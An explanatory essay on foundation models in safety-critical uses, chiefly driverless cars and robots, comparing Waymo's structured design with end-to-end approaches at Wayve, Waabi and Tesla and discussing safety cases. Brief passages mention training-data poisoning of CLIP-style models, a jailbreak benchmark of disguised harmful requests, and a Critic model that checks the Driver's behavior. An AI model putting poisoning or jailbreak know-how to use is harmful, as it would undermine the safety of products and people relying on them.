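# Foundation Models as a General Basis for AI, and the Limits of Their Generality in Safety-Critical Use

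## What foundation models are and what safety-critical use demands

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The approach has spread from language to images, computer code, medicine and robotics, and it now underlies driverless cars that carry passengers through cities. In most of these uses a mistake wastes time or money, but in driving and medicine it can injure or kill someone. Engineers in those two fields have traditionally had to show that a particular product is safe in a particular use. That requirement is hard to apply to foundation models, because developers build them before anyone has settled what all the uses will be.

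The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford University report with more than a hundred authors. The report defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, and OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with captions.

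Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" to convey the models' "critically central yet incomplete character". Such a model is central because many products depend on it, but incomplete because somebody has to build on it before it is useful. The builder may be a different company with a purpose that the model's developers never foresaw. This matters for safety because, as Bommasani and colleagues wrote, it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system in the hands of specific users than about the effects of a model that could end up in any number of products.

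### From raw data to a driving decision

The first stage, pretraining, uses a task whose answers are already in the data. To train BERT, Google's researchers hid words in sentences and had the model predict them, as in "I like ___ sprouts". This is called "self-supervision". Because nobody has to label the data, the training set can be far larger than people could annotate by hand. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the method's power to scale, which required faster chips, much more data and the Transformer, a neural network design that makes good use of both. Pretraining is an older idea, as researchers had long trained a network on one task and reused it for another.

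Developers can then adapt the model in several ways. Prompting changes only the input and leaves the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) alone. For example, a language model given an article followed by "TL;DR" tends to continue with a summary. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples from the target task. It can update all the parameters or only a few, and some methods that update a thousandth of them perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Distillation trains a smaller, faster model to imitate a large one, for uses where the large one would be too slow or expensive to run.

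Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company uses most of this in one product. Google trains Gemini on broad data with no particular product in mind. Waymo uses Gemini to train a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and fine-tunes the VLM on camera footage and tasks from its own driving. A second component, the sensor fusion encoder, runs alongside the VLM and quickly merges what the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) detect over time. A third component, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

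Waymo's full foundation model is too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo adapts it to driving as a "teacher" and distills the teacher into a smaller "student" that runs on board. A separate validation layer checks each path the student generates. Waymo deploys new versions only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

Waymo illustrates what the general model adds with the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive on. The vision-language model (VLM) can signal that there is a fire, prompting the car to turn around or take another route. Few driving logs contain burning cars, but Gemini's training text and images contain many. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and limited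 in spatial awareness when used alone. The sensor fusion encoder handles cases that need a faster response. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gave an example in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*: an object appears from behind a parked car, and "milliseconds really matter".

### Emergence and homogenization

Emergence is one of two words that Bommasani and colleagues used to sum up the significance of foundation models. It means that a system's behavior is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Their main example is in-context learning, the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was better at this than its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-3 to do this and had not expected it to.

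The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt thought this definition of emergence too loose. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he reserves the word for a qualitative change that results from a quantitative one, as when ice melts at a certain temperature. Arithmetic, for example, appeared in GPT-3 with a thirtyfold increase in model size. The two senses of emergence create different problems for safety engineers. A behavior that nobody designed has no specification to check it against. And if abilities can appear abruptly with scale, failures can too, so tests of an earlier model are a weak guide to how its successor will behave.

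Homogenization means that many products are built on the same few models. By 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, developers were adapting almost every leading language system from one of a handful of base models. The large advantage is that an improvement to a base model can benefit everything built on it, but defects spread the same way. Their report cites an experiment on CLIP-style models in which an attacker could plant a targeted error by altering as few as two of three million training examples. Any product built on the poisoned model could inherit that error. Steinhardt adds that a widely used base model is hard to replace, so known faults may remain for years.

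Shared models do not necessarily produce identical results. *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) distinguishes the homogenization of models and methods from the homogenization of outcomes for people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested how far the first leads to the second.

A single company can also build several systems on one foundation model. Waymo derives three from its model: the Driver; the Simulator, in which the Driver is trained and tested; and the Critic, which looks for bad driving. Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But because the Driver and the Critic share a foundation model, a blind spot in that model could in principle appear in both.

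### The dispute over the name

Some prominent researchers objected to the word "foundation" as soon as it appeared. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Jitendra Malik (2021), who works on computer vision at Berkeley, rejected the suggestion that language models could be the basis for AI research as a whole. He argued that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that models that had only read about that world were "castles in the air". He did not object to the method, and his own group had pretrained on one set of images and fine-tuned on another in 2014.

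In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) objected that large pretrained models were unreliable. Programmers can write a web browser because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files with practically no errors. Large pretrained models, by contrast, could do a bit of almost everything, but "there is precious little that they can do reliably". The evidence was a set of blunders by GPT-3 and BERT, which are now long outdated, but the standard of reliability does not depend on those examples and is close to the one a safety engineer would apply.

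In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang explained that they chose "foundation" over "foundational" because one can speak of shaky foundations, and they thought the existing ones were shaky in significant ways. They did not claim that these models alone were the foundation of AI. They replied to Malik that a foundation model need not be a language model, since developers can train one on images, video or other sensor data.

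Driving has developed in the direction suggested in that reply. Engineers in the field use the term "foundation model" freely, but usually for something narrower than Gemini or GPT. Waymo writes of "specialized foundation models". NVIDIA offers developers a driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that they can use as a teacher for smaller models, a critic, a source of labeled data or a starting point for new tasks. These are domain foundation models, which developers train mainly on one domain's data and reuse for many tasks within it. Gemini, GPT and Claude are general-purpose models, made for no domain in particular. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a component of Waymo's driving model gets much of its knowledge from Gemini.

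Specialized training sometimes works better even where general data is plentiful. Bommasani and colleagues cite LegalBERT, a model pretrained only on legal documents that outperformed the more broadly trained BERT at classifying legal text. The success of a "foundation model" in driving is therefore not necessarily a success for general-purpose models, though it is easy to mistake for one because specialized and general-purpose models share the name.

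### Hazards, conditions and safety cases

A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, which depends on how the model is used. The same VLM might write captions for a photo library, where an error is a nuisance, or determine whether the lane ahead of a car is open.

Suppose a road crew has closed a freeway lane. The hazard, meaning the situation that can lead to harm, is a car traveling at speed into a space where people are working. Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways because some had entered construction zones, according to a June 2026 headline in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026). The harm depends on the setting as well as on the model's error. Overlooking a traffic cone does no harm in a photo library and may do little at walking pace in an empty parking lot.

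For this reason engineers specify an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two narrow examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighborhood in good weather. Withdrawing a company's cars from freeways removes the freeway hazard without changing the model's parameters, but it also makes the cars less useful.

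Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A car may be safe without assurance, but nobody can know that it is. The usual way to justify this confidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

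For the closed lane, the claim might be that the car enters freeway work zones at no more than some very low rate. The argument might be that its sensors detect cones and signs early enough for it to stop, and that a runtime guard, a separate component that can block a proposed action, rejects any path through the closure. The evidence would have to support each step. It might come from test tracks and from closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. A replay of recorded traffic is weaker evidence because the other vehicles don't react to the car. If every test took place in daylight, the safety case does not cover a crew working at night.

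In June 2026, the UN adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which follow the safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The developers of a base model cannot write such an argument in full, since they do not know which road the vehicle will be on, how fast it will be going or who might be standing there. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that they publish measurements instead, much as makers of metals and plastics supply data sheets. An engineer needs the steel's data sheet to design a bridge, but it does not show that the bridge will stand.

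### Driver assistance and full autonomy

How much a driving system's safety case must prove depends on whether a person is monitoring the road. The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to take over at any moment, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over when it requests it. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person within its operational design domain (ODD), and a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

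These levels describe the role that the designers intend for each party, regardless of what the parties actually do. Under the standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The safety case for a Level 2 car relies on a human to catch its mistakes, so the car can make mistakes that would be intolerable in a robotaxi, although people may not actually catch them. At Level 4, the system has to deal with its own errors without relying on a human.

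Waymo concludes that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", and that full autonomy needs a purpose-built system. Waymo has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its rival Tesla sold supervised driver assistance for years before it offered robotaxis, and in August 2026 *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the cars in that city appeared to be operating without supervision. Driver assistance can evidently be developed into autonomy. Judging the safety of the resulting cars requires a record of driving without human supervision, and miles driven with an attentive driver on board cannot simply be counted toward it.

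### Training, engineering and assurance

Training, engineering and assurance can each be specific to a domain. Training is specific when a model is given the domain's data and tasks, as when Waymo fine-tunes a vision-language model on its own footage. Engineering is specific when it builds the rest of the product around the model, which in a robotaxi means the lidar, the maps, the fast sensor fusion and the layer that checks each path. Assurance is specific when it establishes that the result is safe enough for a particular use, based on that use's hazards, conditions and acceptable risk.

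A developer may be able to skip one of these and still need another. A hospital might take a general-purpose model with no special medical training, restrict it to drafting dosage advice, and have a second program check that advice against the patient's records. It would have skipped domain training and done some domain engineering, but it would still need evidence that the combination works on its wards. A carmaker might train a model on a billion miles of driving without ever constructing a safety case. In practice the activities overlap. Waymo uses its simulator both to train the Driver and to test it, but improving the Driver in simulation does not by itself show that the Driver is safe.

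Much of the disagreement about foundation models in cars and clinics comes from using evidence about one kind of work to answer a question about another. If a general-purpose model reads X-rays as well as a specialized one, that is a reason to doubt that domain training is needed, but it doesn't show how often the model will miss a tumor in a given clinic or who would notice. General models may well improve until special training is unnecessary, and perhaps some of the special engineering too. The harder question is whether they could ever make it acceptable to deploy a system without safety evidence made for that use when its errors can injure people.

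## The case for one general model across domains

Several makers of self-driving vehicles and robots believe they can already skip much of the training and engineering that each new city, vehicle or robot used to require. They train one large model on varied data, then adapt it lightly, or not at all, for each new use. Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, has argued for end-to-end learning since 2017. Waabi, a Canadian company, applies similar ideas to trucks, as Tesla does to its own cars and Google DeepMind does to robots.

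These companies mean different things by "general". Wayve calls its model general-purpose but trains it mainly on driving, so it is a domain foundation model that should work in any city and any vehicle. Robotics laboratories are making the broader bet that a model trained on text and images of every kind can also learn to move a robot's hands.

### Why hand-built systems are expensive to expand

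Wayve's co-founder and chief executive, Alex Kendall, made this case in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. When Kendall started the company, engineers usually split driving into perception, mapping, planning and control, and wrote much of each part by hand. The cars also depended on high-definition maps. A company that works this way must map each new city before it can drive there, and its engineers must keep adding rules for situations such as a double-parked van, inevitably missing some. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* gives the example of an autonomous car that got stuck in wet concrete in 2023.

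Wayve replaces these parts with end-to-end driving, in which one neural network turns sensor data into motion. One attraction is that engineers no longer have to decide in advance what perception should pass to planning. A planner that receives only a box labeled "pedestrian" cannot use the fact that the person is looking at a phone.

Kendall concedes that the contrast has become less sharp, because every serious developer now uses deep learning somewhere. Kendall says the remaining difference is that older companies still rely on hand-designed interfaces between components, detailed maps and a lot of hardware. Kendall also thinks combining a learned system with a rule-based one often produces "the worst of both worlds". Waymo, which objects to pure end-to-end systems, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles with a more structured design. A company can evidently succeed with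 a structured design in the cities it has prepared for, so Wayve's argument is strongest as a claim about the cost of adding more cities.

Tesla has moved in the same direction as Wayve. According to *Wayve Perception Stack*, an unofficial technical comparison, Tesla switched from a modular design to end-to-end planning with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, although its vision system remained somewhat modular. Tesla builds both its software and its cars, whereas Wayve has to fit its software to other companies' cars, with different cameras and sometimes radar or lidar, which gives it a commercial reason to care about generality. Kendall puts world production at 90 million cars a year, of which Tesla makes a couple of million.

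### What a model learns from varied data

Kendall also argues that driving in different places has much in common, and that a model can learn the common part if its data are varied enough. His best example is Wayve's expansion from Britain to the United States and then Germany. In the United States, the model needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10 percent of its best performance. It had to learn to drive on the right and to turn right at a red light. In Germany, it could already drive on the right but had to learn that turning right on red was not allowed. Kendall says that each new market has needed "exponentially less data".

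Wayve also found that some skills transferred better than others. Kendall reports that safety and smoothness of the ride were nearly the same in every country. Performance was weaker on what Wayve calls "utility", meaning navigation, road signs, unfamiliar languages and local driving customs. This supports the idea of a shared core, but utility errors can also affect safety, since a car that misreads a no-entry sign may meet oncoming traffic.

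Robotics researchers apply the same reasoning to robots. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a large language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly. It hoped that what the model had learned about the world from general data would help it act there. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a later model that, when shown a coffee mug, could work out how to grip the handle with two fingers and approach it safely.

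A model can also transfer skills between robots. Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* reports that Gemini Robotics 1.5 transferred skills from the grippers of a two-armed robot, Aloha 2, to the more intricate hands of the humanoid Apollo without special tuning. Researchers had previously built a custom model for each robot.

Kendall also expects driving and robotics to benefit each other. As Wayve's AI learns to handle objects, he told Ingenia, "I think that'll improve its driving and vice versa". This is still a forecast, because Wayve's published road results all come from a model trained to drive.

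### Situations that no engineer listed

Driving rules written in advance can't cover everything a car will meet on the road. On the day of the Sequoia Capital interview, Kendall's car came upon a worker rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing. The car had to judge whether the worker was about to step out or whether it could pass. "You're never going to see every experience in your training data," Kendall said, so a safe driver has to reason about new situations from what it already knows.

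Wayve tries to develop this ability with world models, which predict how a scene will change. Its first, in 2018, had only 100,000 parameters and simulated a road image of 30 by 3 pixels. The current one, GAIA, generates realistic video from several cameras at once. Engineers can use it to simulate near-collisions and other events that are too rare or dangerous to record. Kendall credits this kind of training with behavior that nobody programmed, such as edging forward at a blind turn until the car can see and slowing down in fog.

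Asked whether any unusual cases still gave Wayve's cars trouble, Kendall answered, "There are loads." Kendall's argument relies on the model's ability to generalize from limited data. In Kendall's view, a model with unlimited data would amount to a lookup table, and nobody could afford to build it. Anecdotes about a carpet or a foggy street show that the model sometimes generalizes, but not how often it fails.

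### The cost of each new use

If one model learns what is common to many uses, a developer can spread the cost of training it over all of them. Wayve regularly trains a large base model and then produces smaller versions for particular sensors and onboard computers. Kendall says the base model accounts for more than 99 percent of the cost, time and effort. In 2025, Wayve let journalists ride in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after the company started driving in the city and working with the vehicle. Robotics offers a similar saving. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours.

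Kendall's 99 percent figure compares the training of the base model with the work of specializing it, and excludes the work of showing that the finished car is safe. If each vehicle and place needs its own safety evidence, the total saving will be smaller than the figure suggests.

### Wayve's 500 cities

Wayve's largest public test of these ideas was the AI-500 Roadshow, which aimed to take one model to 500 cities by the end of 2025. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports on the first 90 cities, visited in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia. The same foundation model drove in all of them without regional fine-tuning, high-definition maps, geographic boundaries or region-specific rules. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of that time in dense urban areas. The routes included hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, stormy highways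 in Montana and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62 percent of the 90 cities, but Wayve also trains on data from carmakers and other companies' fleets. For 47 percent of the cities, its only data were sparse recordings from these partners. For 14 percent, or about 13 cities, it had no prior data, so they are the clearest test of whether the model could drive somewhere new.

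By February 2026, the tour had reached more than 500 cities, according to a funding announcement (Wayve, 2026). Wayve had no prior local data for 219 of them, less than 10 kilometers of driving for 260, and less than 100 kilometers for a further 81. Ten kilometers is perhaps half an hour in city traffic, which is too little to learn a city's streets. Wayve calls all the cities "zero-shot", meaning that it did not fine-tune the model for a city before testing there. The 219 cities without local data also meet a stricter definition, under which the model has had no training on the place at all.

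This is good evidence that Wayve can start driving in a new city without first mapping it or rewriting its software. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because humans supervised the drives and the announcements give the number of cities and hours but not the number of interventions. The 10,000 hours also average only about 110 per city.

Wayve's commercial service still relies on supervision. In September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering rides in London, the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the United Kingdom. Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised and says that every autonomous vehicle on Uber's network must meet Uber's safety guidelines. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars operate under private-hire licenses, which legally require a human. Britain had created a permit for driverless services in May,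 but the London service did not use it. Wayve has tested in London since 2020, so unfamiliarity with the city is unlikely to explain the supervision.

### Waabi's new truck

Waabi tested whether a model trained to drive one vehicle could drive another. It had trained its system, the Waabi Driver, to drive a Peterbilt 579 truck. Waabi (2026) announced in June that the same system could drive a Volvo VNL Autonomous, which has different sensors, controls and physical characteristics. Waabi used no new road data, simulated data or fine-tuning. It says the truck drove on highways and complex city streets without human intervention "since the very first mile".

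Moving a model to a different truck is a demanding test because both its inputs and the effects of its commands change. The cameras may sit at another height, and the same steering command may turn the truck by a different amount. Developers have usually had to collect new data and retrain. Waabi and Volvo still had to do the engineering work of integrating the software with the vehicle. The announcement doesn't say whether a safety driver was on board, and it gives no mileage, so the drive without interventions could have been an afternoon's demonstration or months of operation.

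Waabi wants to go further and use one model, which it calls a "shared brain," for trucks and robotaxis. If this works, the model would handle a wider range of vehicles, but its generality would still be limited to driving.

### Robots in a factory and a simulator

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes the company's robot models as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". On November 10, 2026, the company released a new version, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as its most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes images and instructions and produces movements. DeepMind tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than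 the previous baseline, depending on the type of task.

DeepMind also tried its models on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. As 凤凰网 notes, this was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took.

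A 96 percent success rate is impressive for a humanoid on a real production line, but it means that one attempt in 25 fails. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure, which the success rate doesn't show. Putting a bracket in the wrong container may delay a car, while dropping a heavy part on a worker's foot causes an injury.

The most direct test of generality used models not built for robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it by writing and running code. The ten household and industrial tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and fitting a part onto a cart.

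Each model first had five practice episodes per task, during which it could save notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each time from a copy of its saved files. The practice changed no parameters, so the models adapted to the robot through their saved notes and code.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Astra succeeded every time at the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor task. Some tasks were too hard for every model. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A model that is perfect at one task may be nearly useless at another that looks no harder to a person, so an average score is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular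 job.

General-purpose models now compete with systems made for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them, Astra and Fable, first and second on its index of robot-control systems, although most of the real-robot tasks it tracks remain unsolved. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. This trend challenges the view that robots will always need specialized models.

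### The assurance these companies accept

Kendall still holds that even a sufficiently general model needs safety evidence. He told Sequoia Capital that "we can’t just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He said Wayve needs an architecture that learns from data and also supports a robust safety case for the car's behavior. Wayve has advertised for a safety engineer to analyze hazards, set acceptance criteria and help build an assurance framework for its Level 4 system.

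Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) describes several ways of operating its trucks and states that "Each mode requires a different safety case." When the truck drives itself under supervision, the main safety claim is that two trained people on board can always take control, a claim that no longer holds once they get out.

Waabi also restricts each deployment to conditions for which it has evidence, for example by excluding hazardous cargo or capping the number of miles. It compares its system with a licensed, unimpaired human driving the same base vehicle in the same operational design domain (ODD). For supervised driving, it designs the system so that one platform sign-off covers all vehicles of a given type. By that reasoning, the Volvo would need its own sign-off, even though the Waabi Driver could drive it without retraining.

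Waabi's experience shows how much work can remain after the model drives well. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, had planned to deploy driverless trucks by the end of 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*. That October, Waabi ran trucks with nobody on board, but only on a closed course. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) explains that the driving software had already performed well in complex real-world conditions for many months. To remove the human, Waabi had to add backup power, computing, steering and braking, and build a system to detect and respond to faults. It also carried out a safety assessment. The truck manufacturers' own driverless platforms were not ready because they still lacked some approvals and validation.

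Waabi disagrees with some competitors about what evidence should be used to show safety. It argues that its simulator now matches real trucks closely enough to prove their safety without long mileage on public roads, as Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports. If that is right, a developer could test a new truck or route much more cheaply, but it would first have to show that the simulator is accurate for that truck and route. Waabi acknowledged in a 2023 document that its results depend on how accurately the simulator represents reality.

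DeepMind released a safety test called ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside its new robot model. It contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of the attacks, compared with 82 percent for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. The result is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, and it measures resistance to malicious instructions. A factory would also need to know how often the robot might hit someone while following an ordinary instruction.

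The developers hope to reuse some of the assurance work as well as the model. PlusAI, which builds driverless trucks on end-to-end models, plans to adapt its safety case framework for new environments, vehicles and regions. *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes a method that Wayve and the university developed for testing the datasets behind self-driving systems. The method is based on the operational design domain (ODD), and Innovate UK Business Connect says developers can easily adapt it to new ODDs. A company entering a new country could keep its method and the general structure of its safety argument, but it would still have to check the system against the conditions there.

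## The case for a foundation model inside a purpose-built system

Waymo also builds its cars on large foundation models, but it disagrees with Wayve and Tesla about what else a driverless car needs. Waymo holds that it needs lidar and radar, detailed maps, intermediate results that engineers can read, a separate check on every path, and strict rules for releasing new software. Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, and the chipmaker NVIDIA also combine foundation models with purpose-built parts, for somewhat different reasons.

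Waymo started from the hand-engineered approach that Wayve rejects. It once used many specialized models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo now calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, and prefers a few large models that learn from data what matters in a scene. This is the third of the ten lessons it published on August 26, 2026. Wayve also favors consolidation, so the two companies disagree about how far to take it.

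### Why Gemini does not drive the car

In 2024, Waymo researchers described a much simpler design called EMMA, a driving model based on Gemini that turned raw camera data directly into a path for the car. According to Understanding AI, EMMA showed that such models handle complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, much better than older modular systems. But it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computation for commercial use.

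Both weaknesses arise because EMMA was a language model. Such a model produces its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, so its response can be slow and its timing hard to predict. Delays matter because a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 44 feet every second. These models can also misjudge where an object is, overlook it, or report one that isn't there. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

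Language models have become faster and more capable since 2024, and this part of Waymo's case could weaken as they improve. But Waymo repeated both criticisms in its August 2026 lessons.

### A burning vehicle, from the sensors to the path

Waymo's solution is to run the VLM beside the faster sensor fusion encoder. Its example of a burning vehicle shows what each contributes.

The car's lidar measures the shape and position of the stopped vehicle to within millimeters. Its cameras capture color and detail, including the flames, while radar tracks the speed of surrounding traffic and works through fog and dust that would block a camera's view. A high-definition map supplies the permanent layout of the road. Waymo treats the map as one more input, which lets the onboard computer devote more of its processing to what is new or moving.

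The encoder turns the sensor data into a list of objects and a set of embeddings. The list here would include a stationary vehicle with open lanes beside it. The embeddings are strings of numbers that encode details no engineer specified, such as the way a pedestrian's head is turned.

Meanwhile, the VLM signals that the vehicle is on fire. It can be slow here because a fire is usually visible from some distance. The world decoder uses both sets of information to propose a path, perhaps a U-turn. The validation layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws. If the turn would take the car in front of an oncoming truck, the layer blocks it.

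Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" and a non-negotiable part of driving without a human. It also describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so the layer itself needs evidence that it works.

Any such check could miss the danger in this example, because a path through the open lane beside the fire might hit nothing and break no law. Unless the validation layer can also recognize the danger of fire, the car's safety depends on the VLM doing so. Waymo therefore relies on its general-purpose component for safety in the situations that component was added to handle, even though Waymo does not let it drive alone.

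### Intermediate outputs that engineers can read

A network that converts pixels straight into steering commands gives engineers little to examine when it makes a mistake. If the car clips a traffic cone, they can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect the cone or detected it and steered badly. With Waymo's design, they can check whether the cone is on the encoder's list of objects.

Waymo keeps such readable outputs for objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. The validation layer uses them to check paths while the car is driving. They also let simulations run with less computation, because moving a few hundred objects takes far less than generating every pixel of every camera image. Waymo can also use them to measure specific quantities when it evaluates or trains the Driver, such as the distance the car left when it passed a cyclist.

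Waymo passes embeddings between components alongside the readable outputs because a list of objects leaves out information. It trains all the components together, so when the decoder produces a bad path in training, the error signal travels back and adjusts the encoder and the VLM too. Waymo can therefore keep the components separate without specifying by hand all the information that must pass between them.

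This arrangement makes the system easier to inspect, but not transparent. The decoder uses the embeddings as well as the readable list, so a correct list doesn't prove that the car chose its path for reasons an engineer would recognize. Engineers can still test whether the encoder finds the objects it should, which they couldn't do with a network that produced only steering commands.

### The Simulator, the Critic and the decision to release

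Waymo's case depends as much on simulation and evaluation in the cloud as on the software in the car. Waymo distills the Simulator and the Critic as well as the Driver, which makes it practical to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles.

For simulation, Waymo again adapts a general model to driving. The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments and was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the traffic, or simulate what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and an escape from a fire. Simulators trained only on a company's own driving logs have little basis for generating such scenes.

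Waymo trains the Driver in these simulations with reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions and penalizes bad ones. It also uses driving logs from its fleet. The Critic searches the logs for poor behavior, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator and Critic test whether the revised Driver has improved. Waymo says its release decisions combine several quantitative methods with expert human judgment.

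Some safety researchers distrust heavy use of simulation. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in the same article that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models "will most certainly lead to deaths".

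Waymo responded by citing its low rate of serious crashes and internal benchmarks of its simulator's realism. The crash record is evidence about the whole system on the roads where it has driven, not about how accurately the Simulator represents a tornado, which the cars have presumably never encountered. The Critic that judges the results also shares a foundation model with the Simulator. The strength of Waymo's process is that it feeds problems found on real roads, as well as in simulation, back into training. That helps most with problems common enough for the fleet to encounter.

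### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, who wrote the ten lessons, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Even the best AI models hallucinate, and a car can't fix an error by reloading, as a chatbot user can.

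Scale matters because a fault that appears once in a million miles might never show up in a small test program, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week would encounter it several times a week. Neither the interview nor the ten lessons specifies Waymo's safety bar or how far the end-to-end systems fell short of it, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap was large or whether a newer model would close it.

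In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) reads several of the lessons as a rebuke to Tesla, though Waymo doesn't name the company. Tesla relies on cameras alone and trains its network on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain responsible. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's models had far better perception with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, and that better AI can't fully make up for poor sensing.

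Developers of end-to-end systems reply that structure can also be dangerous. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argues that pre-programmed safety logic easily fails in unforeseen situations. His example to follow is the human driver, who stays safe by becoming more cautious when it is unclear what will happen next, according to IT之家's *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes in Understanding AI that a modular system was much easier to debug. Tesla abandoned it because "codifying human values was really difficult".

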